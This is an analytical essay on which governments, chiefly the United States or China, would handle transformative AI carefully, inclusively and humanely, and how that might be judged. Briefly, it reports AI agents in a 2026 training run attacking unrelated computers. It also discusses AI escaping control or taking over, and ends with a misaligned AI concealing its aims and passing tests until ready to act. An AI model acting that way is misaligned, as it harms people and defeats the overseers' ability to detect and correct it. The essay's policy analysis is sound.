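# Which governments are more likely to use transformative AI carefully, inclusively and humanely, and how that could be judged

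## What the question asks and what the three standards mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy, science and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within years. A state that had it well before the others might gain great power over them, so it may matter which state that is. In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, raised this issue in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether some governments are more likely than others to see that people use such AI "carefully, inclusively and humanely". He also asked what we should hope a government or a company "literally does" once AI lets it speed up science and technology dramatically.

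He answered neither question. The first depends on the second, since nobody can say which government would use such power well without some idea of what using it well involves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, lists large choices that would have to be made, including how to keep whoever controls the AI from taking over, how to handle new weapons, what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of space. Karnofsky returned to the subject in February 2022. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, he described what he and Luke Muehlhauser called the "AI deployment problem", which is how and when to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to having their own. He guessed that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on such questions.

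### How a head start could become a decisive lead

Karnofsky argues that AI could be transformative by speeding up research. In his account, for most of history more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when societies began using new wealth to make people richer instead of to support more people. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers would restore the loop, because wealth would buy more AI, which would produce more ideas. In a later post, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he supposed that such AI might do hundreds of years' worth of research in a few months. A country that built it a few months early would then have technology that was in effect hundreds of years ahead. Even if AI made research only a hundred times faster, a six-month head start would be worth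 fifty years of research at the normal pace.

In 2021 he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. Some people in the industry now expect it much sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if the field's scaling trends held for another year or two. His company sells AI, which is a reason to give his forecast somewhat less weight.

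A decisive lead, which the literature calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is an advantage so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder can keep it indefinitely. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a military route to such a lead, in which robot factories that multiply quickly would give the leader both a technological edge and sheer numbers, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

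The leader might not need to fight at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out an economic route. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice as large as another stays twice as large. If AI can turn output into more labour, the growth rate itself may rise with size, which Forethought modelled as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k a constant. Take two economies on this path, one double the other. When the larger has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size of the smaller. (The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can describe only a stretch of history.) Trade complicates this, because countries that trade grow as a bloc, and a country would need more than half of world output to leave all the rest behind. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial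 revolution, however, and a similar rise would take the American share to roughly 70%.

The harder objection is that followers can copy the leader by imitating or buying its technology, spying, or taking its products apart. Forethought tentatively concluded that the United States or China could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country moving a hundred times faster would stay ahead anyway. That seems right as long as the follower has no comparable AI of its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind.

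The most systematic treatment is Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, which simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations imitation eroded the early lead, while in others even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. This could happen without AI that improves itself, because wide use of AI gave the leader experience, as well as income to invest in more hardware. The results show what is possible and are not a forecast, since Sytsma assumed that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control.

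The evidence so far supports the sceptics. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, without opening a lasting gap in capability. But people built that AI at human speed, so this is weak evidence about whether a gap would compound once AI did most of the research.

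### Competition and caution

Karnofsky sorted views on how to respond to transformative AI into two frames. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops it first. This includes whether the developer will be an authoritarian regime, whether its leaders will understand the risks, and whether they would use the technology to entrench one group's dominance. On the last point, he wrote that there was no government he felt great about.

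In the "caution" frame, how the change happens matters most. He ranked the possibilities from worst to best. The worst is a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The second worst is a scramble in which rival powers expand or attack as fast as they can, each afraid that another will make its rule permanent. Negotiated rules between countries would be better. He thought the best outcome would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people worked out what they wanted.

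The two frames often lead to opposite policies. Someone worried about who wins will want to speed up AI at home and take a hard line abroad, and someone worried about haste will want neither. The frames can also support the same policy, since a cautious person might want one country far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken. Karnofsky gave weight to both but feared that people would overrate competition, because they like stories of good guys against bad guys, are too sure which is which, and find speeding up their own side exciting and lucrative. The American government, at least, has embraced the competition frame. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House compared AI with the industrial revolution, which pulled some economies far ahead of others, and said the administration was laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

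How much weight each frame deserves depends largely on how hard it is to keep AI aligned with human intentions. If it is easy, who leads matters most. If it is very hard, the main danger is the rush to build AI, and the argument that racing does more harm than good starts from this assumption. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

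His question about governments straddles the two frames. It asks about the "who", but "carefully" is a word from the other side.

### Turning three adverbs into tests

Karnofsky did not define "carefully", "inclusively" or "humanely". People who disagree about governments need tests of conduct to check one another's judgements, because any government can profess good intent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn noted in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that nearly every state has ratified the two main United Nations covenants on human rights, and that the exceptions at the time of writing included China for the one on civil and political rights and the United States for the one on economic and social rights. Ratification therefore does little to distinguish governments, since many harsh ones have ratified both covenants and the two leading AI powers had each ratified only one.

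Careful use means testing before acting, slowing down when risks are unclear, admitting failures and avoiding steps that cannot be undone. The most telling sign would be a government holding back a system it wanted because people outside the project had found a danger in it. A careful government should also report accidents before outsiders discover them and keep its decisions reversible, for instance by putting end dates on emergency powers.

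Inclusive use gives people outside the ruling group, including foreigners, a say in decisions and a share of the gains. Evidence of a say includes decisions that opponents, courts or other states changed against the government's wishes, but not consultations that never changed anything. Evidence of a share is what reaches people who have nothing to offer in return.

Humane use means refraining from cruelty, killing and domination, especially towards people who cannot resist. Restraint towards people who can retaliate may only be prudence, so the best evidence is how a government treats prisoners, unpopular minorities and people under occupation, and whether it punishes officials who abuse them. Published country scores measure parts of this.

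A government can meet one standard while failing another. A state that develops powerful AI at a few sealed sites, tests each system for years and releases almost nothing may be very careful, but it is not inclusive, because nobody outside the programme has a say and few people benefit. Its secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how careful it is. Conversely, a government that gave everyone free access to a system able to help design pathogens would share the technology generously but take a terrible risk.

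Bostrom and his co-authors had already drawn up criteria for good policy on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in all areas. They asked how the prospect of such AI should change a person's existing priorities, without defending any one moral theory. For example, someone who cares about economic equality might need to give it more or less weight in the special circumstances such AI would create. Their criteria fall into four groups, which only partly overlap with Karnofsky's terms.

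| Group | What good policy would bring about | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence and early benefits from it; good safety techniques and a cautious approach; drastic stabilising measures if nothing else would avert catastrophe; little chaos | Careful, though the wish for speed pulls against it |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; support for widely acceptable aims that cost little; no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power | Inclusive |
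| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; foresight about how many new beings to create | Humane, extended beyond people |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that adapt | None, apart from some overlap with careful |

As the last row shows, a government could mean well by all three standards and still fail because nobody in charge understood the technology or could act in time. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, therefore needs to be judged separately. The efficiency row raises a harder conflict between the standards than the secret laboratory does. Bostrom and colleagues allowed that preventing catastrophe might take intensive global surveillance or a single authority over the whole world, and either would be very hard to reconcile with the other two standards.

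On sharing, they argued that whether a government reliably gives something matters more than how much it gives. Suppose the world economy grew some 50 to 75 times larger, about six doublings. Then 5% of output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. In such a world, it would hardly matter whether a rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. A moderately generous government that reliably gives something would therefore be a safer choice than one that swings between giving lavishly and giving nothing. The argument does not apply to sharing power over decisions, because more output does not create more power to share. They wanted power widely spread because most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives.

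They also warned that familiar norms might stop working. If AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, people's consent to an arrangement would no longer show that it was fair, and the tests of whether people have a say would need revising.

### Whose conduct, and when it matters

"America" or "China" in this debate can mean at least four things. The state is the country, which outlasts its rulers. The regime type is the set of rules by which rulers gain, use and lose power; Germany was the same state in 1932 and 1934 but had a different regime type. The current leadership is whoever holds office now. One administration set the aim of AI dominance in the White House document, and a successor could drop it. The fourth meaning is the country's AI companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive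 tasks. Their managers answer to owners and customers as well as to the law. Karnofsky now works at one of these companies, Anthropic, as he discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

A good record for one of the four need not carry over to another. A country with admirable courts can still have a reckless president, and a prudent president's successor may not be prudent. Forethought considers a scenario in which a small group seizes the American government and runs it through obedient AI. The state would be the same, but little would remain of the regime that people had judged.

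How a government would use transformative AI matters only if people can control the AI. Karnofsky wrote that the other issues "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy, but that an AI beyond control might itself end up at the top of that hierarchy. Governments still affect whether people keep control, because a hasty one makes losing it more likely.

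A government, rather than a company, must also decide how the AI is used. It could do this through laws, ownership or a credible threat of seizure, without building the system itself. Karnofsky left open whether to hope for government projects or private ones. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (February 2023), he said he was nervous about most of the ways governments might get involved. Forethought thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found it "strikingly plausible" that a company would.

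Finally, the lead must be large enough to matter, which is a question of degree. Even a lead well short of world domination would let a government choose who gets access to the best systems and on what terms. If rivals stay close behind, the bargains they make with one another will matter more than the character of any one government.

If each condition had an even chance of holding, and the conditions were independent, the question would matter in one case out of eight. They are probably not independent, because a government with a long lead has time to make its AI safe and also has more reason to take the decision away from a company.

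## The case for governments that answer to voters

The most common answer to Karnofsky's question is that transformative AI would be safest with an accountable government, meaning one that voters, courts, legislatures and a free press can check and remove. People who hold this view usually want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, where the Communist Party allows no rival. Some mainly fear what a dictator could do with such AI. Others also expect democracies to use it well, which is a stronger claim and needs more support.

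### Why supporters want democracies to lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner states this fear most fully in Situational Awareness, the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. Every dictator until now has needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and has ruled people who might revolt. A ruler whose robotic forces always obeyed would face neither danger, and could use AI to screen every citizen for disloyalty. He argues that the first dictatorship to obtain superintelligence could therefore become the first permanent one. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong makes it unwise to count on that.

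Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". If nobody knows, the worst mistake is to let one group make its present beliefs permanent, and the best protection is a system in which people can experiment, compete and correct errors. Someone who dislikes much of what America stands for could accept this argument. It also counts against an American government that used AI to silence its opponents, and Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist the temptation to misuse it.

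Dario Amodei of Anthropic started from a more hopeful view of AI but reached a similar policy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described what AI might do for health, prosperity and peace, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to advance democracy by default. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported it.

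Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* turned to the dangers of AI in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his line "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and his warning that China, already a high-tech surveillance state, was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. China was still several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he saw no reason to boost its AI industry in that time. He also called for democracies to pass new civil-liberties laws and to be very cautious about autonomous weapons and surveillance.

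By September Amodei was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, his plan is for outside evaluators to work inside every leading company and for companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

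Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and his former White House colleague Tantum Collins make this case in *The Bitter Struggle*, due out in November 2026. Its publisher says the book calls on democracies to achieve preeminence in AI but treats the conflicts AI will cause within democracies as the deepest challenge. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Buchanan says the United States must also keep AI from concentrating too much power in companies and in the state. He suspects that China is overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

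Aschenbrenner and Buchanan both value a lead partly because it gives a country time. Aschenbrenner imagines that developers might have to stop for six months to make sure a dangerous system can be used safely. A country two months ahead would finish such a pause four months behind, while a country two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months. He doubts that a treaty could provide that time, because a party that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent lead. Once America had clearly won, he would offer China a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* reports that Buchanan wants to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

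The arithmetic would apply equally to a Chinese lead, however. It favours democracies only if they would use the time for safety, and having time does not guarantee that they would. The summary of Buchanan's interview in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* likewise notes that leadership in computing power gives the United States "time, not safety".

The New Indian Express also points out some tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow China by more than the pause slows America. But the newspaper cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

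Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI did outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control the AI. These questions bear more on how urgent the danger is than on which government to prefer, because a person could find Amodei's fears exaggerated and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

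### Why needing votes might change how a ruler behaves

The most exact explanation of why an accountable government would behave better is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all rulers want to stay in office, not that elected leaders are kinder than dictators, and they ask whose support each ruler needs.

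They call those people the winning coalition. In a democracy it may be about half the voters, and in a one-party state perhaps a few thousand officials and officers. A ruler can reward supporters with private favours, such as jobs and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water and honest courts. Favours become more expensive as the coalition grows, because the ruler has to pay each member, while a public good costs the same however many supporters benefit.

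Suppose a country has a million people and its ruler has $100 million to spend. Let G be the amount that goes on public goods, and suppose this is worth 0.05√G dollars to each resident, so that each further dollar does a little less good. The ruler splits the rest equally among W supporters. Each supporter then gets

(100,000,000 − G)/W + 0.05√G.

The ruler wants this sum to be as large as possible, because otherwise a rival could outbid him. The sum is largest when G = (0.025W)², if the budget can cover that amount.

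| Supporters the ruler needs | Spending on public goods | Worth to each resident | Favours for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $625 | $1.25 | about $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $6.25 million | $125 | about $940 |
| 200,000 | $25 million | $250 | $375 |
| 400,000 | $100 million | $500 | nothing |

The first ruler spends almost nothing on the public and the last spends everything, although both are equally selfish. In the last case, people who voted against the ruler get the same clean water as those who voted for him.

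The theory also considers the size of the selectorate, the pool of people from which a ruler can draw supporters. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a pool of 100,000, a supporter who helps a challenger take power has roughly a one in a hundred chance of a lasting place among the new ruler's supporters. Where the winner needs half of all voters, the chance is about one in two. The autocrat's supporters therefore have more to lose by changing sides, so he can pay them less and keep more for himself.

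If AI made the budget a hundred times larger, both the first ruler and the last in this simple model would hand out nearly all the new money as favours. The first would give his 1,000 supporters about $10 million each, and the last would give his 400,000 supporters about $25,000 each. Even in the last ruler's country, the other 600,000 people would get no cash.

The argument has two limits. Foreigners are not part of any leader's winning coalition, so it gives no reason to expect generosity towards them. It also takes the coalition's size as given, although AI could shrink it. Aschenbrenner's dictator with obedient robots would need hardly anyone's support, and an elected leader with the same robots might need fewer supporters too.

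### Finding mistakes and replacing the people who make them

A free press and a legal opposition also make a government more careful by helping to expose dangers. Someone inside a project who notices a danger can tell outsiders without going to prison. Journalists and rival politicians gain from publicising it, and leaders correct the fault because they fear a scandal. Under censorship, the insider may be afraid to speak, or nobody may be able to publicise the warning, and the ruler himself may never hear of the danger.

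On the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks. CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and USG is the United States government.) One reader made this point about AI in reply. He thought the world would be less likely to learn of accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, and cited China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replied that the leading AI companies publish little wherever they are. The first reader had himself mentioned the most awkward example for his argument, which is that the American government built the atomic bomb in secret.

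Events in 2026 partly support the argument. During a training run that summer, software agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task. The New Indian Express notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. Amodei then used the episode in his public argument for slowing down. This is the kind of exposure the theory predicts, but it involved a private company. A secret government project would be a harder test, and the precedent of the atomic bomb is not encouraging.

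Elections let a country change course without waiting for a ruler to die. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that American policy could shift radically if AI upended ordinary people's lives, because voters would have a few chances to demand it before anything became permanent. Another thought the best argument for America was that someone "much more ethical" would replace President Trump within four years. That argument depends on who the successor is, and elections can also replace a good leader with a bad one. A stronger argument is that leaders who expect to leave office have a reason not to build tools of control that their opponents will inherit.

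Voters also have to be able to replace a government in time. American presidential elections are four years apart. If the decisive period lasted six months and was equally likely to begin at any point in that cycle, the chance of a presidential election falling within it would be one in eight. Counting midterm congressional elections, the chance of a national vote would be one in four. If the period lasted two years, the chance of a presidential election would be one in two, and some national vote would be certain. So the power to replace a government helps a good deal if AI transforms the world over several years, but little if it does so in months.

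### Whether a democracy can tie its own hands

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) deals with promises to other countries. Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a great war may limit its own power because its advantage will not last. Weaker states have reason to resist now and turn on it later if it dominates them. They are more willing to accept its leadership if it joins them in institutions where they have a say, and the rules of those institutions may keep serving it after its strength has faded.

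The weaker states will agree to this only if they believe the winner will keep its word. Ikenberry argues that democracies are easier to believe because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because a sudden change of policy usually needs the agreement of many people. His main example is the settlement after 1945, when the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and shared economic institutions.

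A decisive lead in AI would undermine this reasoning. A state that could keep its advantage indefinitely would not need to insure against future weakness, and its partners could not punish it for breaking a promise. A democracy that wanted others to trust it would therefore have to make binding commitments early, while it still needed their chips, energy or markets. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China only once America was clearly going to win. By then, whether America kept a promise of noninterference would depend almost entirely on its future leaders and voters.

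His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, under which America helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully and they gave up nuclear weapons. Outsiders can read the same history differently. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that it shows how the first countries to get a technology keep others from following, and cites Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear arsenal in return for security assurances, as a warning.

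### The argument from moral progress

Some people who favour a democratic lead in AI think average welfare might still be fairly high under a Chinese one. They reason that leaders whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent and might tolerate more of it. Planning by superintelligent AI might also avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which led to mass famine. They are unsure of this, because authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed their control even when firmly established.

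They expect such a future to lack moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. Each change began with people whose views most of their contemporaries found strange or offensive. Such people need to be able to publish, organise and persuade others, and a state that settles moral questions by official doctrine gives them little room to do so. If our own beliefs contain errors as serious as those of the past, a government that locked in those beliefs would make the errors permanent. The loss could be enormous if the future holds vastly more beings than the present, some of them digital. On this view, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could outweigh most of the harms for which people usually criticise China's government.

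This is Aschenbrenner's point about error correction on a longer timescale. The argument depends on the type of regime, not on any claim about Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy. One reader in the LessWrong discussion cited Christian Welzel's 2011 study of survey data from 87 countries. In that reader's summary, Japan ranked above the United States and Britain in support for values such as personal autonomy and free expression, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge.

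China's governing ideas have also changed, most obviously when the party turned to markets, so a party-state can revise its doctrine. But that turn came after Mao's death, and Aschenbrenner fears a regime that could survive such moments unchanged. It is harder to say how much progress open societies would make if left alone. They too farm animals on an industrial scale, and a free society can argue about an injustice for generations without ending it.

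### What someone from neither country could expect

Much of the case so far concerns what governments owe their own citizens. Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked what that case offered him. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would serve the national interest of whichever power built it, and asked whether anyone had justified assuming that the American version would be better.

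Several replies appealed to American ideals. Saying that its principles apply to everyone helps America's case on inclusion, because foreigners can at least accuse it of hypocrisy, and some of its own citizens will take their side. But it may hurt the case on domination. As one reader noted, a government that believes its values are universal has more reason to impose them on the whole world, while a power that thinks its ways suit only itself might leave others alone.

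Another reply was that people from almost every country have settled in the United States, and many still care about relatives and others "back in the old country". This partly fills the gap in selectorate theory, since an Indian or Nigerian who cannot vote in America may have a cousin who can. It works best for countries with large, well-organised communities in the United States, which are not necessarily the countries that most need help.

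Other readers relied on habit. One argued that the United States had supported its allies in the early Cold War, when it was vastly more powerful than they were, and might do so again, but added that this had been obvious a year earlier and no longer was. Another thought earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but expected the current one to seize any new power it could. These judgements concern one set of leaders, and they weaken the general case only if the checks on such leaders fail.

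Voters and elections protect foreigners only indirectly. Press reports help them more, because anyone can read about an accident in an American laboratory. Binding institutions would help most, provided the United States had joined them in time. Foreigners judging whether the United States will include them should therefore look mainly at its treaties and its past conduct abroad, including its wars and aid. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) raises the possibility that countries outside the contest will have less influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing see AI mainly as a race.

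The size of the advantage matters as well as which side has it. One reader supposed that the chance of catastrophe was 15% with American AI and 22% with Chinese AI. On these invented figures, a person could prefer an American lead and still oppose an all-out race for it, if the race raised both risks by more than seven percentage points. Another reader observed that the choice is more often whether a Chinese system arrives six to twelve months after the American one or three to six months after it, and rarely between AI in America and AI in China.

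### Who gains from the race story

Some of the most vocal advocates of a democratic lead in AI would profit from one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a possible market worth $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

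Amodei's proposals could benefit today's leading AI companies. Chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models would hold back Chinese competitors. He also wants an exemption from antitrust law so that companies in democracies can agree on how fast to advance, which might let the present leaders protect their position. The *New Indian Express* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually end up acquiring the regulation that governs them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance.

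Amodei has acknowledged part of this. In the January essay he ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the expertise and may influence many millions of users. He called this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company. In September he noted that his calls for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Alberto takes him at his word, because one can find weaknesses in the argument without rejecting its message.

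Few people in this debate are disinterested. Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Buchanan does not run an AI company, but he helped shape the chip controls he now defends. These interests don't make their arguments false, but the fact that they hold a view adds little to the reasons they give for it.

We can judge the companies' intentions better by what they give up than by what they say. Chip controls mainly burden Anthropic's rivals, so its support for them is weak evidence of its intentions. Letting independent evaluators work inside the company is stronger evidence, because they could find faults that delay its products or embarrass it before a share sale. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI then said it would do the same. How much the companies are giving up will depend on whether the evaluators can publish what they find.

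## The case that China's government could be as careful or share more

Some people who distrust the Chinese Communist Party still think it might handle transformative AI about as carefully as an American government would. They reason that a party determined to keep power would stop any AI it could not control. Others think China might spread the gains more widely among its own citizens, or that it would be slower to use force abroad. These claims rest on different evidence, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

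### A party that fears for its power

Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, explained the argument about control in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih said the party is very afraid that a foreign enemy or someone in its own ranks will use AI to take its power, so it wants a way to stop everything. His main evidence is a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology and sits on the party's top leadership body, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

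Shih expects the party to choose people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI and give them the job of stopping it in an emergency. He was "all but certain" that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek already had someone who could shut its AI down. He inferred this from the fact that every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

Some people who fear misaligned AI argue from Shih's account that the more the party cares about holding on to power, the more it can be trusted to stop an AI that might take that power away. An American government might hesitate to interfere with private companies until a public outcry forced it to, and by then a misaligned system might have escaped. The party's caution could protect everyone, even though its motive would be deplorable.

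They also see signs that China will accept slower AI progress for other goals. It has rejected Nvidia's H200 chips even though the US lifted its ban on selling them, and its courts have protected some workers replaced by AI. But refusing the chips also helps China's own chipmakers, and the party may think it needs those companies to win the AI race in the long run.

### How seriously Chinese leaders take the danger

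Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, now warns that AI may take control from people. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, by the media executive Hejuan Zhao (2025), reports his view of China's leaders. He thought they were "far more likely to have a good understanding of what AI is" than Donald Trump, and more likely to grasp the threat to human existence, because many of them are engineers. He said that countries could work together to prevent an AI takeover because no government wants one. He suggested that some European countries, Singapore and South Korea might begin, with China as an important partner, and that the United States might join later.

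Hinton and other experts met at least one of these leaders, Shanghai's party secretary Chen Jining, in July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Two days later, Hinton warned of an AI takeover in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference there, according to Jin and Qian's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025). Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* summarises a Financial Times report in which he cited his invitations to Shanghai as evidence that many Chinese officials understand the danger. The invitations suggest that officials were willing to hear the warning and let others hear it. But a city that wants to lead in AI has other reasons to welcome a Nobel laureate, and Hinton was describing what leaders probably understand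 rather than decisions he had watched them make.

His point about engineers is weaker than it sounds. Ding's technical training was in forging metal, and Shih doubts that such specialised knowledge necessarily makes anyone a better leader. Shih told Patel that Xi Jinping cares a lot about technology, but only because he wants to win the competition with the United States. Still, Shih thought Xi was probably better prepared than American leaders, because Chinese experts brief the top leadership all the time. People who had lectured to the Politburo told Shih that its members asked real questions afterwards.

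Official documents are better evidence. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework in 2024 that did not rule out future AI copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

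The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further that November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language on the subject. But he adds that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Three days later Trump met Xi, and the next day he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

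Even so, Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is a long way off and worry more about political and social risks, such as a mass movement strong enough to topple the party. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, put the security of the regime first when he listed six main risks from AI in September 2026, according to the Bulgarian report *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (Vesti.bg, 2026). NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* describes his fear that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society.

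The party could therefore lose power to an AI that escapes or to a country that gets far ahead. It currently acts as if the American lead were the nearer threat. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the people building and regulating China's leading models do not intend to slow down while America refines its own. If an AI could escape sooner than they expect, they may slow down too late, however much they want to keep control.

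### Whether the brakes would work

An official with the power to stop an AI system may be afraid to use it. Shih says that Xi has moved most decisions into small groups where almost everyone is junior to him, so nobody debates policy with him, and that he purges people who are slow to carry out his orders. Someone at DeepSeek who could shut a system down would know that Xi wants to be able to stop dangerous AI but also wants to beat the United States. Stopping an important project over a danger that might not be real could end that person's career.

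Warnings can also get lost on the way up. If a warning had to pass through four officials, and each passed it on four times out of five, it would reach the top only about 41% of the time. An insider in China can't turn to a free press instead, so they have to hope that someone higher up is willing to listen.

Defenders of the control argument can reply that the party works hard to learn about threats to itself. Shih told Patel that lower-level experts have many channels for informing those above them. He also thinks Ding probably rose partly by sending Xi information about other leaders in Shanghai, which suggests that bad news about rivals reaches the top quickly. But a fault in an AI project is usually bad news about the official who runs it. The party would be better at learning about such faults if the people watching for danger reported directly to Beijing and had no stake in the project's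 success.

Those people would also have to recognise the danger. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih's first example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could control it. A misaligned AI that was hiding its aims would not produce such material. It might praise the party, pass every political test and do its work well until it was ready to act.

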